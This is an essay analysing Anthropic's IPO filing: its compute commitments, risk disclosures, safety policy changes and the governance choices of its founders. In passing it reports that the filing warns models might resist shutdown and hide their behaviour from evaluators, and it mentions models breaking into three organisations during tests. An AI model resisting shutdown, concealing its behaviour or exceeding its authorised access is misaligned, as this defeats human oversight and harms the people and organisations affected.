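Anthropic says in the S-1 that it has consistently had more demand than computing power, so it did buy too little, as Amodei had said it might. It then committed to buying much more. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. This suggests that Anthropic buys more in response to its sales than to its leaders' forecasts.

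Estimates of Anthropic's total computing commitments differ because the company left the figure blank in its filing. Tom's Hardware adds up the named deals to between $782 billion and $807 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower figure, which UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* divides into $417 billion in agreements and up to $150 billion in reserved capacity. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, Reuters had reported at least $518 billion from an earlier draft, about 80 percent of which Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. The highest estimate includes deals that Anthropic can leave, so it overstates what the company certainly owes.

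The yearly cost is a better guide to the risk. By spreading the amount of each deal over its term, Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals with stated amounts will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything.

| Supplier | Amount | Average per year | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | $32 billion | Only after a default |
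| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | $37 billion at full delivery | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | $16 billion | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | $11 billion | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | $7 billion | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or doesn't deliver |

An amended filing raised the minimum Anthropic must spend with Google to $121.3 billion, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic owes its minimums even if it uses less computing power. Under the Amazon deal, for example, it would owe another $30 billion if it had used only $80 billion of computing power by April 2036, Mint's *Explained* reports. Anthropic's customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1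 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

Even so, Anthropic hasn't made the trillion-dollar bet that Amodei described. According to thezvi, its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $67 billion a year, and it had $131 billion on hand. Revenue needs to grow by about half to cover the five deals, and it grew by 45 percent in that quarter alone. If it stopped growing for a year, Anthropic would be about $36 billion short before salaries and other costs, and it could afford that shortfall. If it also left the SpaceXAI deal, the other four would cost about as much as its current revenue. A company could sign these contracts because it expected demand for AI to keep growing strongly, without believing that a country of geniuses was near.

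The contracts limit how far Anthropic can act on its warnings. Amodei says it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but of the deals in the table, only the one with SpaceXAI would let it leave for that reason. Under the others, it would keep paying for machines it no longer wanted to use for training. A short pause would cost much less. Two-thirds or more of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, and it had customers waiting, so it could use some of the idle capacity to sell them more of its existing models. It would lose those customers only when a rival released something much better.

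### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of the S-1 to the US securities regulator on 1 June 2026. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to sell shares. Anthropic filed the S-1 publicly on 26 October.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that some of its own people share this concern. The company says models might resist being shut down, and that it may become less able to measure how well they follow human intentions as they get better at hiding their behaviour. It also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

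The insurance warning matters because shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Suppose an AI accident would cost the world $20 trillion and has a 1 percent chance of happening, for an expected cost of $200 billion. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, its shareholders' expected loss is at most $15 billion. Investors therefore have much less reason to prevent the accident than everyone else does. This is a good argument for the mandatory tests Amodei wants, even if he were insincere.

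CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports more specific warnings about self-improvement: models might pass hard-to-detect flaws to their successors, and new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate. In an amended filing, Anthropic said it might soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated progress, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It also admitted that it had sometimes been slow to recognise acceleration, which METR had criticised. It doesn't currently expect that Claude could safely build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

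But Anthropic's business plan depends on going in that direction. On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets "closing the loop" as the core of the plan and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund "a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

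The filing forecasts a milder effect on jobs than Amodei does. Anthropic expects economic disruption "similar to what has happened with previous technologies but greater in magnitude", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Amodei wrote in January that he would bet pretty strongly against AI following the course of earlier technologies. The company also mentions a $200 million commitment to work with governments on the economic and social effects of AI. That equals about three days of its spending on computing power in the second quarter, which totaled $5.6 billion.

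In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic counts lost jobs and other harms only as possible costs to itself. He found one passing mention in the filing of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. He wants the company to publish a second document on risks to the public. The request is reasonable for a public benefit corporation, though he runs the register of AI harms that such a document would draw on.

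Anthropic also lists its leaders' candour as a risk, warning that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation". Nolan includes Amodei's reputation among the risk factors. The company's lawyers therefore want to mention every danger, so that shareholders can't later claim that nobody warned them, but they don't want to describe any of them too vividly.

That may explain why readers had such different impressions. Nolan, comparing the filing with other prospectuses, thought these were perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz, comparing it with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere, thinks the company plays the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment failures as ordinary engineering problems. In September, Hubinger wrote that the company did "not yet have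 a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as The State of AI reported.

The milder tone counts against the idea that Anthropic frightens people to raise its value, since in that case it would most want to frighten investors. But it also means the company changes its emphasis to suit its audience. Lawyers and securities rules can explain much of this, but they would still have allowed the company to state Amodei's own estimate of the odds prominently.

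Years of such warnings don't seem to have deterred investors. In September, while the filing was still confidential, Reuters reported that Anthropic could raise as much as $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

### Where belief and business disagree

Amodei has long argued that safety and profit go together. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he told Fortune that customers want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. Where that's true, good conduct doesn't reveal his motives. Decisions reveal more when the leaders' beliefs conflict with the company's business interests.

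| Decision | Cost to Anthropic | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Government work, a court case | Belief |
| Dropping the pledge to pause alone, February 2026 | None | Both |
| Proposing mandatory tests, June 2026 | High if it becomes law | Mostly belief |
| About 6 percent of research computing power for safety, July 2026 | Small | Mostly business |
| Pausing risky training environments, August 2026 | Several weeks of some training | Both |
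| Admitting embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Some secrecy | Both |
| Leaving the wider slowdown to the industry, September 2026 | None | Both |
| Founders giving away 80 percent of their wealth | High for them, none for the company | Belief about inequality |

The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence that the leaders mean what they say. Anthropic rejected government terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei warned about both uses in his January essay, and accepting the terms would have been far easier. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the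 label in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects it may suffer "significant reputational harm" however the case ends.

The same month, Anthropic weakened its main promise about its own development. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that, under the version that took effect on 24 February, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

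The change follows from the strategy. If it's safer for a cautious company to lead, that company shouldn't stop and let a careless one pass it. But the remaining promise applies mainly when a pause would do the company little harm, and lapses when the race is close and companies are most tempted to cut corners. Other companies could make the same argument, and if each will pause only when it has a clear lead, at most one could pause at a time.

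In a footnote to his June essay, Amodei argues for keeping such policies flexible because fixed lists of safety requirements tend to go wrong. He says unimportant requirements end up taking 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. That is a good reason to revise the tests, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should drop the promise to stop when a model fails them. A company can keep changing its tests and still commit to acting on the results. UA.News reports that Anthropic is now considering another revision, meant to keep people in control of AI development.

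Under the February policy, Anthropic decides for itself whether to stop, but the mandatory testing law proposed in June would let the government stop it. Amodei promised substantial financial backing for the proposal and suggested that the most powerful systems might later need stricter rules, like those for nuclear material. The law would also bind his rivals, so a company with his strategy could accept it much more easily than a pause on its own. The cost of testing would also burden smaller competitors more. Still, the proposal is better explained by belief in the forecasts, because few companies that cared only about sales would ask for a regulator with the power to block their main product.

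Anthropic's spending on safety is less impressive. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that safety work got about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing in one July week that the company sampled. That week may not be typical, and some safety research needs people more than chips. But if extra alignment research is as valuable as Amodei says, Anthropic could do some of it now by doubling safety's share to 12 percent, without waiting for any rival to agree. That would leave less computing for improving its models, and the company told investors that new models drive its revenue.

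Anthropic's pause in training was a response to events. On 31 August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, according to Anadolu Agency, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Either sincere concern or fear of lawsuits and regulators would have led a company to pause after that. The pause doesn't seem to have slowed Anthropic's products much, since it released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September.

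Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Wang and Soni note this alongside Anthropic's statement to investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. The timing looks bad, but Amodei's essay called for companies to slow down together, and the new model had no doubt been in preparation for months. Embedded evaluators were the only part of the plan that Anthropic promised to act on alone. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as confirming that the rest needs the whole industry to take part.

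Whether this is principle or convenience depends on how much a company could slow down by itself without losing its influence. Anthropic has tried few of the options between full speed and a complete stop. It is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for its own research, but its proposed law would require 60 to 90 days. It could adopt the longer wait now and drop it if a rival began to pull ahead. That would show the industry that the rule was workable and set Anthropic back much less than a pause would.

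In January, Amodei mentioned the founders' promise to give away 80 percent of their wealth. A founder who owned 1 percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion would have a stake worth $15 billion and would keep $3 billion. The pledge suggests that the founders take Amodei's warning about concentrated wealth seriously, and it makes simple greed a less likely motive. They still have an interest in a high share price, which would give them more money to direct to causes they choose. Outsiders also can't tell whether the founders will keep the promise until they have given the money away.

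The founders will mostly keep the power to make these decisions. In 2023, Vox reported that they were handing control of the board to outside experts with a limited financial stake in the company. Amodei still cites this body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as a model for holding AI companies to account. But according to thezvi, the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special class of share, and can overrule the trust with the employees' support. Amodei told CBS News in 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few people making such decisions. The arrangement protects the founders from shareholders who want faster growth, so they won't be able to blame investors if Anthropic refuses to slow down.
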